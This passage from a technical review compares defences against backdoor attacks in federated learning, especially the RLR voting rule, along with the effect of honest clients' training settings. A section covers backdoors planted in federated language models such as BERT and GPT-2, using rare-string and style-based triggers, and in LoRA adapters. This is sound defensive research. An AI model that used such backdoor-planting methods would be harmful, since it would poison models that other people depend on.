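A backdoor's success also depends on honest clients' training settings. Lachnit and Karame examined 15 attack papers and found that researchers chose these settings largely ad hoc. In the original A3FL code, honest clients' learning rate drops sharply just as the attack begins, which makes their updates smaller and the malicious ones relatively larger. With a constant learning rate of 0.02, the backdoor's average success rate after the attack fell by about 42%, although main-task accuracy fell by up to 9.7%.

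They then varied one setting at a time for four attacks on CIFAR-10, with ten of 100 clients per round and a malicious share of 10%. The attackers could adjust the corresponding setting in response. The table gives the drop in the highest success rate that each attack could achieve, in percentage points.

| Change in honest clients' training | A3FL | Chameleon | DarkFed | FCBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
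| Learning rate from 0.05 to 0.5 | 4.3 | 51.8 | 41.3 | 32.3 |
| Passes over local data from 2 to 20 | 13.0 | 62.2 | 35.5 | 27.3 |

These effects are as large as those of many defences. With the settings that Lachnit and Karame recommend and no defence, Chameleon's success rate fell from 72.3% to 12.3%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. Main-task accuracy fell from 88.9% to 84.7%. A3FL's success rate fell by only about ten percentage points while the attack lasted, but its backdoor faded much faster afterwards.

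The settings can also change how effective a defence appears, so a ranking of defences from one set-up may not hold in another. Under FoolsGold, Chameleon's success rate fell from 71.5% to 11.6%. Under Bulyan, a rule that combines Krum-style selection with averaging near the median, it rose from 9.5% to 27.3% because the attacker had tuned its own settings as well.

Lachnit and Karame did not test RLR, and their results may not apply to it directly. If nine honest clients send +0.01 on some coordinate and one malicious client sends −0.10, the average is −0.001 and the model moves in the attacker's direction. If the honest clients double their learning rate and send +0.02, the average becomes +0.008 and the model moves in their direction. The vote is nine to one in both cases. A higher honest learning rate can therefore help RLR on FedAvg where the vote margin is large. But if it changes only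 the size of the updates, it does not affect which steps the server reverses or the result of a majority vote.

Longer local training also changes the direction of updates. With non-i.i.d. data, it fits each client's model more closely to its own examples, so honest clients may disagree more and RLR may reverse more useful steps. A setting that protects plain averaging could therefore make RLR less accurate. The server's learning rate also differed between the tests, with Wilkerson and colleagues using 1.0 and Dao and colleagues using 0.1 for every defence that has such a rate. The lower rate does not affect the votes within a round, but it slows both the planting and the removal of a backdoor.

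### Language models, small adapters and real deployments

These figures for RLR all come from image classifiers. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *How Robust Are Language Models against Backdoors in Federated Learning?*, compared norm clipping, noise, Multi-Krum and FLAME on the language models BERT and GPT-2. Defences that screen out suspicious clients worked better than clipping or noise but needed much more computing. The study did not test RLR or majority voting. Dao and colleagues attacked two language models, one trained on Reddit posts and one on tweets, with success rates above 95%, but did not test any defences on them.

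RLR would at least add little computation on such models. In the benchmark, it took 0.37 seconds to combine a round of updates, compared with 0.35 for FedAvg. Its effectiveness would probably depend on the trigger. One attack that Kim and colleagues describe uses a rare string such as "cf". Like the rare words discussed earlier, this string would get few votes on the parameters specific to it, so RLR would probably reverse the malicious step. Another attack rewrites whole sentences in a subtly different style. It uses ordinary words, so honest clients would also vote on the parameters involved. Neither prediction has been tested yet in these comparisons.

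Results for voting rules in ordinary training may not apply to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a large model and trains only two small matrices for each selected layer, adding their product to the original weights. The server would count votes on far fewer coordinates, each of which affects many of the model's weights. *Watch Out for the Lifespan* (Vuillod, Moëllic and Dutertre, 2025) studied backdoors in an image model with 85.9 million parameters, of which the smallest version of LoRA trained only about 81,000. Once a backdoor was fully planted, it lasted longer when the matrices were smaller. The only defence in the study was norm clipping.

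Vuillod and colleagues also found that which attack looks strongest can depend on how long the attacks last. This makes it harder to compare the 300-round attacks in BackFed with experiments in which malicious clients take part throughout.

Dao and colleagues and Wilkerson and colleagues both tested RLR only in simulations. Dao and colleagues kept the number of clients fixed, but they caution that real clients may join and leave unpredictably. If only 20 of 33 clients report back, the majority that RLR requires at $\theta = 7$ rises from 61% to 70%. A server that does not adjust the threshold would therefore reverse more steps when many clients drop out.
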